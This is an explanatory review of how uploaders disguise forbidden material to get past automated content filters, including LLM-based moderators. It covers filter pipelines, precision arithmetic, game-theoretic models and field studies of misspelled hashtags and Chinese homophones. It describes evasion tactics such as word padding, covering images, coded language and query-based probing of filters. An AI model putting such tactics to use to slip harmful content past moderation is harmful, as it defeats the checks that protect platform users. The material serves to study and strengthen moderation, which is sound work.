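# How uploaders disguise harmful material to pass automated content filters, and how well the filters hold up

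## How automated filters screen uploads, and what evading them means

Content moderation means deciding which user posts an online platform will carry. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read or watch, so software makes most of the first decisions. According to company figures published by the trade site IT-Online, the short-video service TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first three months of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads. Its automated systems removed 178 million of those videos. These figures work out to roughly 400 million uploads a day.

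A filter is any automated system that allows an upload, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. Some uploaders try to get forbidden material past the filter by altering it or disguising it as something else. The intended audience still has to understand the result, which limits how much uploaders can change. Research on filter evasion examines the gap between what software detects and what people understand, and whether platforms can close it without blocking a great deal of permitted material.

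### The path of one upload

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed with the state's attorney general in April, is one detailed public account of the process. Platforms use different tools and order the steps differently, but they generally start with the checks that take fewer resources. Suppose someone uploads a short video with a caption, a voice track and on-screen text.

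Hash matching is the check that requires the least computing. The platform computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files on a forbidden list. For known child sexual abuse imagery, TikTok uses lists from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), distinguishes cryptographic hashes from perceptual ones. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when a file changes slightly, so it can also find a resized copy. Neither helps with a video that nobody has catalogued. Matching also can't distinguish a human rights group posting war footage as evidence from a terrorist group posting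 the same footage as propaganda.

A new video therefore goes on to classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely it is to break a rule. One checks the frames for objects such as weapons, another scores the audio, and a third scores the caption and hashtags. Other software converts speech and on-screen words into text, which takes less computing power to analyse than pictures. If that software garbles a word, the text classifier never receives the original. Classifiers can assess material that isn't on any list, but they make mistakes that few people would make. According to the TSPA guide, Facebook's system once mistook pictures of onions for nude body parts.

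Platforms may send harder cases to a large language model or to a multimodal model, which takes images, and sometimes sound or video, as well as text. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes platforms reserving such models for sarcasm, cultural nuance and complicated harassment because they are expensive to run. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025), a paper on moderating video at industrial scale, describes a system in which a light model discards low-risk videos and the multimodal model runs only on the rest. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for some of the company's own products, in which small, fast classifiers pick out content in a sensitive area and a slower reasoning model judges it against a written policy. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in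 some launches.

When a light model selects which uploads a stronger model checks, an uploader only has to evade the light one, because anything it scores as harmless never reaches the stronger one. If the light model forwards 90% of violations and the stronger model catches 95% of those, together they catch 85.5%. Improving the stronger model can't raise that total above 90%.

Platforms also check the account behind an upload. To find bots and spam, TikTok looks at how people operate their accounts. Platforms keep blocklists of banned users, and allowlists of news outlets or public figures whose posts need a stricter check before any penalty.

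The platform then has to turn these scores into a decision. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). TikTok publishes a video if its systems find no violation, removes it automatically if they find a clear one, and sends uncertain cases to staff. A published video can still be sent back for review if a user reports it or it gets many views.

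The time each route takes can be estimated from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels as an open data stream. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed labels on 10.6 million posts from 2025. The median delay was 7.1 seconds for a pornography label and 8.4 days for a rudeness label. The paper attributes the short delays to automation and the long ones to human involvement. This is an inference, but it agrees with Bluesky's own transparency report. A disguised post sent down the slow route may stay up for a week, which can be nearly as good for the uploader as passing the filter.

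The division of work between software and staff is still changing. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to newer AI systems wherever they consistently beat the company's existing methods in testing. People will still write the policies and make the most consequential decisions, including final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts.

### Scores, thresholds and rare violations

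A classifier gives each post a score, say between 0 and 1, and the platform acts on posts that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more permitted posts by mistake. Choosing a threshold is hard because violations are rare.

When few uploads break the rules, even a filter with low error rates can be wrong about most of what it flags. If a platform receives 10 million uploads a day and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, break the rules, a filter that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will find 9,500 violations and miss 500. It will also flag 99,900 of the 9,990,000 uploads that follow the rules, so fewer than 9% of its 109,400 flags will be correct.

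The general formula takes three quantities: *p*, the share of uploads that break the rules; *r*, the share of violations that the filter catches, or recall; and *f*, the share of permitted items that it wrongly flags, or false positive rate. The share of flags that are right, called precision, is then

precision = (*p* × *r*) / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too. To reach 90% precision while still catching 95% of violations, the filter in the example could wrongly flag only about one in 9,500 permitted items. Few platforms can expect a classifier to be that accurate on difficult material, so platforms raise the threshold and accept more misses. The first row below shows the example filter. The other two use invented error rates to show how a higher threshold increases precision but misses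 more violations.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Violations caught | Violations missed | Permitted items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| Middle | 80% | 0.1% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 9,990 | 44.5% |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 999 | 85.7% |

Moving from the top row to the bottom spares about 99,000 permitted posts a day and lets through 3,500 more violations. It also makes disguise easier, because an uploader only has to bring a post's score below the threshold, not make the post look innocent. If the platform automatically removes posts that score above 0.95, a post that would have scored 0.97 needs very little disguise.

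The 0.1% in the example is a realistic order of magnitude, though the true figure depends on the rule and the platform. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from 540,000 tweets labeled by trained native speakers, that 0.29% of tweets posted on one day in September 2022 were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. At the 0.025% rate, about 2% of the flags from the filter in the first row would be correct. The rate was much higher on Bluesky, where human annotators for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe. That figure covers all of Bluesky's harm labels, including those that put a warning on a post but leave it up.

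Error rates that are acceptable for a common problem can therefore be useless for a rare one. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) makes this argument about a system for finding abusive accounts where about 5% of accounts were abusive. At that base rate, the error rates in the first row would give a precision of 83%. Accounts involved in child sexual abuse are probably rarer by orders of magnitude, so the same system would perform far worse on them.

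Tonneau and colleagues found that no setting of any hate speech classifier they tested gave both high precision and high recall. Many of the false alarms were merely offensive posts, which are much more common on a real platform than in the curated datasets that researchers often use as benchmarks. The scores were still useful for ranking. About half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores, so reviewers who start with the highest scores find hate far faster than they would by picking posts at random. On a platform with 10 million posts a day, though, they would have to review 320,000 posts daily to cover that top 3.2%.

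Judging by the figures they publish, platforms seem to care a good deal about avoiding false alarms. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures cover decisions by both reviewers and software, so readers cannot infer any one threshold from them. They also exclude posts that were missed, because Meta estimates precision by re-checking a sample of the content it acted on, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025).

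Measuring recall means looking for violations among all the items the filter passed. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains why this takes so much work. If one passed item in 1,000 is a violation, an auditor who wants to estimate that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value has to check about 100,000 items.

Singh and colleagues tried to measure both precision and recall on Bluesky, using 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random ones. Precision was 0.837 and recall 0.222, so the service was usually right when it labelled something but missed more than three quarters of what the annotators considered harmful. The recall figure is less certain than its three decimal places suggest. If the random sample is the one in which 2.7% of posts were unsafe, as the matching precision figures in the two papers suggest, it contains 27 harmful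 posts, of which the service had labelled six. A 95% confidence interval on six out of 27 runs from about 11% to 41%, which is low even at the top.

### What counts as evasion

Evasion means changing or presenting forbidden content so that a filter passes it and its audience still understands it. A post too garbled for its audience to understand doesn't count, even if it passes the filter. Nor does a post that the filter missed but nobody tried to disguise.

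*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test that uses Chinese-language posts, scores each rewritten post on both conditions. The first score, *b*, is 1 if the moderation model passes the post and 0 if not. The second, *c*, is a language model's estimate of how recognisable the harmful meaning remains to people. A rewrite succeeds only if *b* = 1 and *c* is at least 0.5, so one that passes the filter by losing its meaning does not count. In a sample of posts that had passed the filter, people agreed with 83.8% of the language model's "still recognisable" verdicts.

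The evasion rate is the share of forbidden test items that a filter passes after they are disguised, but studies differ in which items they include in the total. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026), which tested three commercial image-moderation services, counted only images that a service had flagged before they were altered. Jian and colleagues counted all the rewrites in a group, so posts that the filter would have passed even without disguise can raise their rate.

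Evasion overlaps with a better-known idea from machine learning, the adversarial example, which is an input deliberately changed to make a model err. The change is often too small for people to notice. Researchers usually compute such changes from the model's internal workings, or from a substitute model that behaves like it. Uploaders often don't need these calculations, because their audience will tolerate visible changes to a picture. Alecci and colleagues used only simple, visible alterations, without knowing how the services worked, and some previously flagged images then passed.

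Adversarial examples and evasion overlap only partly. A forbidden picture changed imperceptibly to get through a filter is both, but a harmless picture altered so that the filter blocks it is only an adversarial example. The TSPA guide describes a malicious use of this second technique, in which someone crafts an innocent-looking file whose fingerprint matches that of a forbidden one, then tricks other users into posting it and being penalized.

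### Four classes of disguise

A fan forum for a televised baking contest might strictly forbid members from revealing the winner before the broadcast. They could break this rule in four ways that correspond to the disguises uploaders use on real platforms.

*Altering a copy of a known file.* The forum has fingerprinted a leaked photograph of the winner, and a member posts a screenshot of it with the phone's menu bar across the top. Anyone can see that it is the same photograph, but a strict match can miss it. Loosening the match enough to catch the screenshot risks removing similar images that should stay up. Meta gives the example of a misleading health image. A screenshot of it with a menu bar should come down, but an almost identical version should stay up because two changed words make its headline true.

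Uploaders sometimes cover the part of an image that a filter relies on. For example, someone posts a photograph of a winner with a large sticker over the trophy. Fans can still work out what it shows from the setting and the winner's expression, but a classifier that depends on the trophy has lost its main evidence. *Yuvion VL* (2026), a paper on a multimodal moderation model, lists partial covering among the tactics seen in production.

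*Imitating permitted content.* The forum welcomes recipes, so a member posts a "recipe" with the winner's name in place of the main ingredient. *Yuvion VL* reports that real uploaders similarly make harmful material look like education, news or art. Such imitations are awkward for platforms to filter because genuine education, news and art deserve protection. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers already flagged tweets that only quoted or mentioned hate speech, so stricter filtering of material disguised as news could easily catch real reporting.

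Some users evade filters with coded language. Regulars agree to call the winner "the lighthouse keeper" and congratulate the lighthouse keeper all evening, so no word in the conversation is suspicious. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of potentially harmful teenage videos on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, found such terms in wide use and described them as stable euphemisms that the community recognised, not random slang. Their stability lets an audience learn the code, and presumably gives moderators a chance to learn it too once someone explains it to them.

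### When content or meaning changes

A filter is trained on past content and then classifies new content. If *x* is the content of an upload and *y* is whether it breaks the rules, then P(*x*) describes how common each kind of content is, and P(*y*|*x*) is the probability that content *x* breaks the rules.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a filter was trained on and the data it screens, whether in P(*x*), P(*y*|*x*) or both. It can occur without hostile uploaders. Meta's measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which the company attributed to real-world events.

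Concept drift is narrower and means that P(*y*|*x*) changes over time, so the same content later deserves a different verdict. "Well done, lighthouse keeper" was an innocent remark on the baking forum until the regulars agreed on the code. Ordinary changes in language or a platform's changes to its rules can cause concept drift. To an outsider, a change in labelling can look much like concept drift. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) records a rise in several kinds of violating content that came largely from changes to reviewer training and review procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

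Adversarial drift is a change in the data caused by uploaders adapting to the filter. It can affect either P(*x*) or P(*y*|*x*). The screenshot and the sticker change P(*x*). Such pictures were rare in the filter's training data, but a person who understood them would always have called them forbidden, so adding altered pictures to the training data can help. The lighthouse code changes P(*y*|*x*). The old training data contain the phrase with the label "harmless", and more data of the same kind would make the filter worse, so someone has to notice the new meaning and relabel the examples.

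### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions. For example, the arithmetic of rare violations holds for every filter with the assumed error rates, but it doesn't show whether any real filter has those rates.

Field studies of live platforms can measure how much harmful content stays up, as Singh and colleagues did, but they can't easily determine why. Nobody knows how many of the posts that Bluesky missed were disguised. Harmful posts may also stay up for reasons other than failed detection. Tonneau and colleagues found 80% of hateful tweets still online after five months, which they attribute more to how Twitter allocated its resources than to any technical limit.

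Controlled tests can isolate the effect of a disguise, because researchers submit the same item with and without it. Alecci and colleagues ran a black-box test, in which they saw only each service's inputs and outputs. *EvoHarmBench* is an adaptive test, in which each of up to twelve rounds of rewriting uses the filter's response to the previous round. Researchers choose the items and alterations in these tests, so the rates apply to those choices and not to a platform's daily traffic. Most of these tests also examine a single model, without the account signals, user reports and reviewers that platforms use alongside it.

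Incident reports show that a particular disguise got through a live system at least once, and often how people noticed it. They can't show how often disguises succeed, because failed attempts don't produce incident reports. The source material for *EvoHarmBench* has the same limitation, because all 5,002 of its original posts had escaped moderation before users reported them. The posts are still good evidence of what successful disguise looks like.

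## Formal models of filters and adaptive uploaders

The theory of filter evasion began with junk email. By the early 2000s, spammers were adding ordinary words to their messages and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and when a filter began catching one trick, they switched to another. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this contest as a game. The filter's owner loses a little when spam gets through and much more when the filter blocks a genuine message. Spammers gain from each message that arrives, but every change reduces that gain, because a heavily altered advertisement sells less. They will therefore disguise a message only if some disguise that gets past the filter would lose them less than delivery is worth.

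Methods for handling concept drift existed by 2004, but they treated change as something that simply happens over time. Dalvi and colleagues modeled change as dependent on the filter, and later models of evasion do the same.

### Padding a message with innocent words

Many spam filters of the period added up points for the words in a message. Suppose a filter flags anything that scores 4 or above, and an advertisement scores 5. If the spammer adds three innocent words worth −0.5 each, the score falls to 3.5 and the message passes with its sales pitch intact.

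The points come from counting. In a naive Bayes filter, the usual type at the time, the weight of a word is

weight = ln( P(word | spam) / P(word | genuine mail) ).

A weight of −0.5 means that the word appears in spam about 61% as often as in genuine mail, for example in 6.1% of spam and 10% of genuine messages. If spammers pad their messages with the word until it appears in 10% of spam, the ratio becomes 1, which corresponds to a weight of 0. Retraining on recent mail therefore makes the word useless as a disguise, provided someone has labelled the padded messages as spam.

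Retraining can also harm genuine senders. Suppose a newsletter would score 4.4 without the same three words, and retraining has changed each word's weight to −0.1.

| Message | Without the three words | With them, before retraining | With them, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 5.0 (flagged) | 3.5 (passes) | 4.7 (flagged) |
| Newsletter | 4.4 (flagged) | 2.9 (passes) | 4.1 (flagged) |

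Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses an experiment in which a filter trained on doctored spam flagged more genuine mail as spam.

Padding spam with extra words worked very well against filters trained on real mail. Lowd and Meek's 2005 paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, used 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Without access to the filter, a spammer could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. A spammer who could send test messages needed only about 30 words. Random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them.

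The paper compared a naive Bayes filter with a second type that missed 31% less spam under normal conditions. Padding based on test messages cut the amount of spam blocked by over 99% for the second filter and by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes. The second filter was more vulnerable because it gave some words much larger weights. After retraining on labelled examples of padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. However, the padding in the final test came from the same word lists as the padding in the retraining data, so the experiment shows recovery from a known disguise but gives little evidence of how the filters would handle a new one.

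### Anticipating the disguise

Dalvi and colleagues tried to get ahead of the spammer instead of waiting for examples. Their filter works backwards from the message it receives. If *A*(*x*) is the message that a rational spammer would send in place of an original *x*, the probability of seeing a message *x*′ as spam is the sum over all the originals that would lead to it:

P(*x*′ | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(*x* | spam), over every *x* with *A*(*x*) = *x*′.

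A filter designed to counter disguised spam was tested on 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages when they were undisguised, and all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The filter designed to counter this padding missed 93 and flagged no genuine mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, it missed 164, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

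These results depend on the spammer doing exactly what the filter's designer expects. The formula assigns zero probability to obvious spam that its sender could easily have disguised, since a rational spammer would never send it undisguised. This helps genuine messages that look like spam get through, but it could also let through spam from a sender who changes nothing.

When Dalvi and colleagues ran the contest for several rounds, it also never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Spammers padded their messages with the words that looked most innocent, and retraining the filter made those words suspicious. Spammers then dropped them, so the words became rare in spam and looked innocent again, and the cycle repeated.

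### How much an evader has to find out

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and asked instead how many test messages an adversary must send to find a disguise that serves their purpose nearly as well as any that would pass. Their adversary starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and learns only whether each test message is blocked or passed.

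For filters that add up weights, they proved that the number of tests an adversary needs grows only polynomially with the number of features, which theorists count as feasible. If features can take any value on a continuous scale, the adversary can get arbitrarily close to the disguise that requires the least change. If each feature is either present or absent and every change counts equally, the adversary can find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. In the present-or-absent case, however, it can be computationally intractable to work out whether a given feature affects the filter's verdict at all. Getting past a filter can therefore be much easier than reconstructing it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the result to a wider family of classifiers, in which either the passed items or the flagged ones form a region without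 dents or holes.

In tests on the Hotmail filters, the typical search took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the size of the vocabulary. Lowd and Meek point out that 100,000 test emails may be reasonable for someone who plans to send ten million. An uploader on a social platform, however, can lose their account over rejected posts. But these searches were for a nearly optimal disguise, and an uploader who only wants to get through can stop much earlier.

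Lowd and Meek doubted that making a filter's answers slightly random would protect it, because an adversary can repeat a test and average the answers, while the randomness causes extra mistakes on everyone's mail. They left open whether what an adversary learns about a filter would still be useful after the filter is retrained.

### When the filter moves first

A platform has to put its filter into service before uploaders can react to it. Economists call a contest with this order of moves a Stackelberg game: a leader commits to a choice, and a follower observes it and responds. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied the idea to spam. If *w* stands for the filter's settings and *R*(*w*) for the sender's cheapest response to them, the filter's owner should choose

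*w*\* = the *w* that minimises cost to the filter's owner of (*w*, *R*(*w*)).

If several responses are equally easy for the sender, the owner plans for the most damaging one. The resulting pair of choices is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Earlier work often assumed an opponent who wants to make the filter err as much as possible. Brückner and Scheffer considered this too pessimistic, since spammers want to make money and don't care about the filter's error rate for its own sake. Another approach is to find a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. This assumes that both sides choose at the same time, so it does not fit a sender who can probe the filter first.

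They trained several kinds of filter on small samples of old email and tested them on later mail from four collections. Their best Stackelberg filter significantly beat a standard classifier in 69 test periods and lost in 6, but against a filter based on Nash equilibrium it won only 16 and lost 14. The game-based filters had little advantage on a collection that covered just three months, presumably because the spam had hardly changed. Their lead also shrank as the training sets grew, which matters for platforms with millions of labelled examples. Because the mail was historical, no sender could have reacted to these particular filters, so the tests measure how well the filters coped with several years of change in spam, and only indirectly how they would fare against someone trying to beat them.

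Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, generalised the problem beyond spam. Their opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which parents can raise by filling the attic with books nobody reads. A decision-maker publishes a classifier *f*, which gives +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". A person with true features *x* then presents whichever features *y* maximise

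*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*),

where *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing *x* into *y*. Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so people change their features only if that costs less than 2. The decision-maker wants the verdict on the altered features to match the correct verdict on the originals.

Suppose a content filter gives each post a single score and blocks posts that score above 0.8. Getting a post through is worth 1 to the uploader, but that value falls by 5 per unit of score reduction, because each change makes the post harder for its audience to understand. A reduction of 0.2 cancels the whole gain, so no rational uploader goes further. A forbidden post that starts at 0.95 needs a reduction of 0.15, which takes away 0.75 and leaves the uploader with a gain of 0.25. Any forbidden post that starts above 0.8 and below 1.0 is therefore worth disguising.

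If the platform lowers the threshold to 0.6, the post at 0.95 needs a reduction of 0.35. That costs 1.75, more than passing is worth, so the uploader gives up, as does everyone else whose post starts above 0.8. In general, if passing is worth *g* and each unit of reduction costs *k*, the platform can cancel out the disguise by lowering its threshold by *g*/*k*.

A permitted post that scores 0.7 would have passed under the old threshold, but the new one blocks it. In the model, the honest user who wrote it makes the same calculation as everyone else, spends 0.5 on rewording the post and gets it published, so the filter ends up as accurate as if nobody had disguised anything. Real users may not know that a threshold exists, let alone where it is. Some honest users do use coded language to get past filters, but a platform can hardly count on all of them doing so. Violations are also rare, so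 the band between 0.6 and 0.8 may well contain many more permitted posts than forbidden ones.

Adapting has a cost even for users who can do it, and the cost is higher for some than for others. Someone writing in a second language might face a cost of 20 per unit, so rewording is worthwhile only for reductions of up to 0.05, and the post at 0.7 stays blocked. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that making a classifier more robust to gaming can widen the gap between the costs advantaged and disadvantaged groups must bear to get a fair result.

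Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal classifier when the cost function is "separable", which roughly means that each state has a score and the cost of moving from one state to another is the difference between their scores. The best classifier is then a threshold on that score, shifted to allow for gaming. For general cost functions, finding even a good approximation is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

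### Retraining as a feedback loop

Platforms usually respond to evasion by retraining, and each new filter changes what people post next. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such loops. They write *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear once a model with settings *θ* is in use, and define the model's performative risk as its average loss on the data that it brings about:

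PR(*θ*) = average of loss(*z*; *θ*), with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it would return the same model. Strategic classification is the special case in which *D*(*θ*) comes from people's best responses to the model, and its Stackelberg equilibrium is the performative optimum. Retraining is a way to find a stable model, which may not be optimal.

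Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and people do not react too strongly to changes in the model. Let *ε* measure how far the data shift when the model changes, and let *β* and *γ* describe the smoothness and curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance by a factor of at least 1,000. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never converge.

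They give a small abstract example of failure that fits the baking forum's code phrase, "the lighthouse keeper". Suppose the filter gives the phrase a score between 0 and 1, and the regulars use it as code only while the score is below 0.5. At a score of 0, every use of the phrase is a forbidden spoiler, so retraining raises the score to 1. The regulars then abandon the phrase, and the only people using it are talking about lighthouses. Retraining therefore returns the score to 0, and the regulars start using the code again. Measured by squared error, this filter's loss is 1 in every round, while a filter that stayed at 0.5 would have a loss of only 0.25. Dalvi and colleagues had seen much the same oscillation with spam sixteen years earlier.

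Recent theory suggests that more gradual learning can avoid such cycles. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a learner converges to performative stability if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model, chosen in hindsight for the same data. The oscillating filter fails this condition because it loses 0.75 more than the constant one in every round. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a related remedy, which penalises large changes between successive versions of a model. It also describes a variant that protects underrepresented groups, because a stable model can still treat people unfairly. Neither work tests these general results on a moderation system.

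Stability may not be worth much to a platform. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable model and the optimal one are close together when people react only weakly to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. A platform whose filter no longer changes with retraining could wrongly conclude that it had dealt with evasion.

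### Which attacker to study

While this theory was developing, research on adversarial examples grew into a much larger field, mostly concerned with changes too small for people to see. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) objected to how researchers presented this work as security research. They argued that anyone who studies a particular set of rules for attackers in a security context should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply.

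Uploaders of forbidden images can alter a picture visibly, so the small-change rule seldom applies to them. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about content filters and reports that people use visible disguises on real platforms every day.

There are reasonable arguments for the small-change research. A strict limit on the size of a change gives everyone the same test, whereas "still understandable" depends on the viewer. Stimberg and colleagues themselves see a lot of merit in such work. Gilmer and colleagues accept that researchers should consider future threats, although they would give priority to those with a basis in real situations. Some uploaders also need subtle changes. An innocent-looking file crafted to match a forbidden fingerprint works only if the victims notice nothing odd about it, and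 someone sharing a pirated film wants it to look good.

Stimberg and colleagues found that training image models to withstand tiny changes did not help them against visible disguises. This is evidence, at least for images, against a more ambitious defence of small-change research, which is that such training also helps models cope with large changes. The research has taught people a lot about how models fail, but it is a weak guide to how a content filter will perform against uploaders.

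### Costs, motives and meanings

The game models require a figure for the cost of disguise, which platforms can only guess. In the example with the threshold of 0.6, the platform assumed a cost of 5 per unit. If the true cost is 2.5, uploaders can lower their scores by 0.4, and practically every forbidden post gets through again. If it is 10, they can lower them by only 0.1, so a threshold of 0.7 would have been enough and the platform is needlessly blocking permitted posts that score between 0.6 and 0.7. When costs differ among uploaders, no single threshold is right for all of them.

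Hardt and colleagues tested how much errors in the assumed costs matter, using 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Even when deliberately given the wrong costs, their method beat a standard classifier under even a small amount of gaming. But the gaming was simulated, with every spammer responding perfectly. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the assumption of separable costs strong and somewhat unrealistic, and offers a model that allows other kinds of cost and lets people want different things. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) has the learner adjust its classifier over many rounds without knowing people's costs or their true features. That is closer to a platform's position, since moderators normally see only the disguised post.

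Rationality is a safer assumption for spammers than for uploaders in general, because a spammer who spends more on disguise than the message earns will go out of business. Someone posting out of anger or conviction may keep going anyway, and lowering the threshold might not deter them. Brückner and Scheffer also treat all senders, honest and abusive, as a single player. But real uploaders copy one another, so a disguise that took one person weeks to find may take the next person almost no effort.

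Performative prediction avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require a model of anyone's motives. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the approach relies instead on smoothness, roughly that a small change to the model produces a small change in the data. This seems plausible when someone nudges a picture's score just below a threshold, but less so when a forum switches to a new code word overnight.

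The hardest assumption to defend is that "harmful" has a fixed meaning. In strategic classification, the correct verdict depends on the original post, and disguising the post doesn't change it. This works for a forbidden photograph with a sticker on it, but not for "the lighthouse keeper", whose meaning changes while the words stay the same. Performative prediction can represent such changes because *D*(*θ*) covers both what people post and which posts are harmful. However, Perdomo and colleagues require *D* itself to stay fixed, so that deploying the same model always produces the same data. But communities remember their codes, so a platform that went back to last year's filter would not get the same posts as last year.

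## Field studies of disguised writing

In 2012, after press criticism of posts that encouraged eating disorders, Instagram stopped returning search results for some of their tags and put warnings in front of others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues studied the community's response in *#thyghgapp* (2016), using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users had switched to misspelled versions of the restricted tags, and the misspellings grew more elaborate over time. Participation and support for eating disorders were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used the variants. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), posts with the variant tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community.

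The full headline of that university article includes the claim that banning words makes things worse, which the data cannot support. The people who learned a new spelling may already have been the most committed members, in which case the restrictions separated them from the rest without changing anyone's behaviour. To test this, researchers would need to compare the community with a similar one whose tags Instagram had not restricted. The study's researchers could also collect only posts that were still public, so they could not count the variants that Instagram had already removed. The study is still good evidence that restricting a handful of tags did not break up the community.

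Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) traced how variant hashtag spellings developed across more than two million Instagram posts in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*. Over the years, the variants became more common and moved further from the standard spelling. Newcomers adopted the most extreme variants, and those who did tended to stay active for longer. Posts with more distant spellings also received more likes.

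If users had only wanted to get past the restrictions, they would have had little reason to keep changing the spelling after finding one that worked. Instagram may have prompted further changes by restricting some variants too, but that would not explain the likes. An odd spelling also identifies the writer as a member of the group, so members have a reason to use it even when no filter screens for the original word.

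The signals have kept changing since then. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes a community that now also communicates through shared imagery and sounds, some of which were harmless until a cultural event gave them a new meaning.

### Homophones on Chinese platforms

Many Chinese words sound alike but are written with different characters, so a writer can replace a sensitive word with an innocent one that readers recognise by its sound. The material forbidden on Chinese platforms is often political criticism, and the people disguising it may be doing something that most other countries allow.

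Chen, Zhang and Wilson, in *Tweeting Under Pressure* (2013), followed 280,000 users of the microblogging site Sina Weibo for 44 days. They found substitute words, including homophones, abbreviations and new coinages, in 11 of 37 trending topics, mostly the heavily censored ones. Users began adopting substitutes within hours of the first censorship, and in some topics they did so before any censorship because they expected it.

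Three researchers at Northeastern University analysed more than 800 million posts and saw no chilling effect, the university reported. Censored topics had more active users, who posted more often. This doesn't mean that censorship encouraged the discussion, because censors presumably pay most attention to topics that are already popular. Censorship could have reduced a discussion that would otherwise have been even larger.

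Homophones seem mainly to delay removal. When researchers rewrote previously censored posts with homophones and published them on Weibo, the censors eventually removed the same proportion as before, but the rewritten posts stayed up three times as long. Most of the native speakers who read them clearly understood 99% of the posts. A delay can be enough for a comment on current events, which loses much of its value within days. The censors could not block every homophone without also blocking ordinary posts that use the same characters.

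More recent evidence comes from *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a survey about Weibo with 526 valid responses. Of the users who responded, 79% said that the platform had censored them, most often over current events or the pandemic. They considered homophones one of the three most effective ways around censorship, but the survey did not test this.

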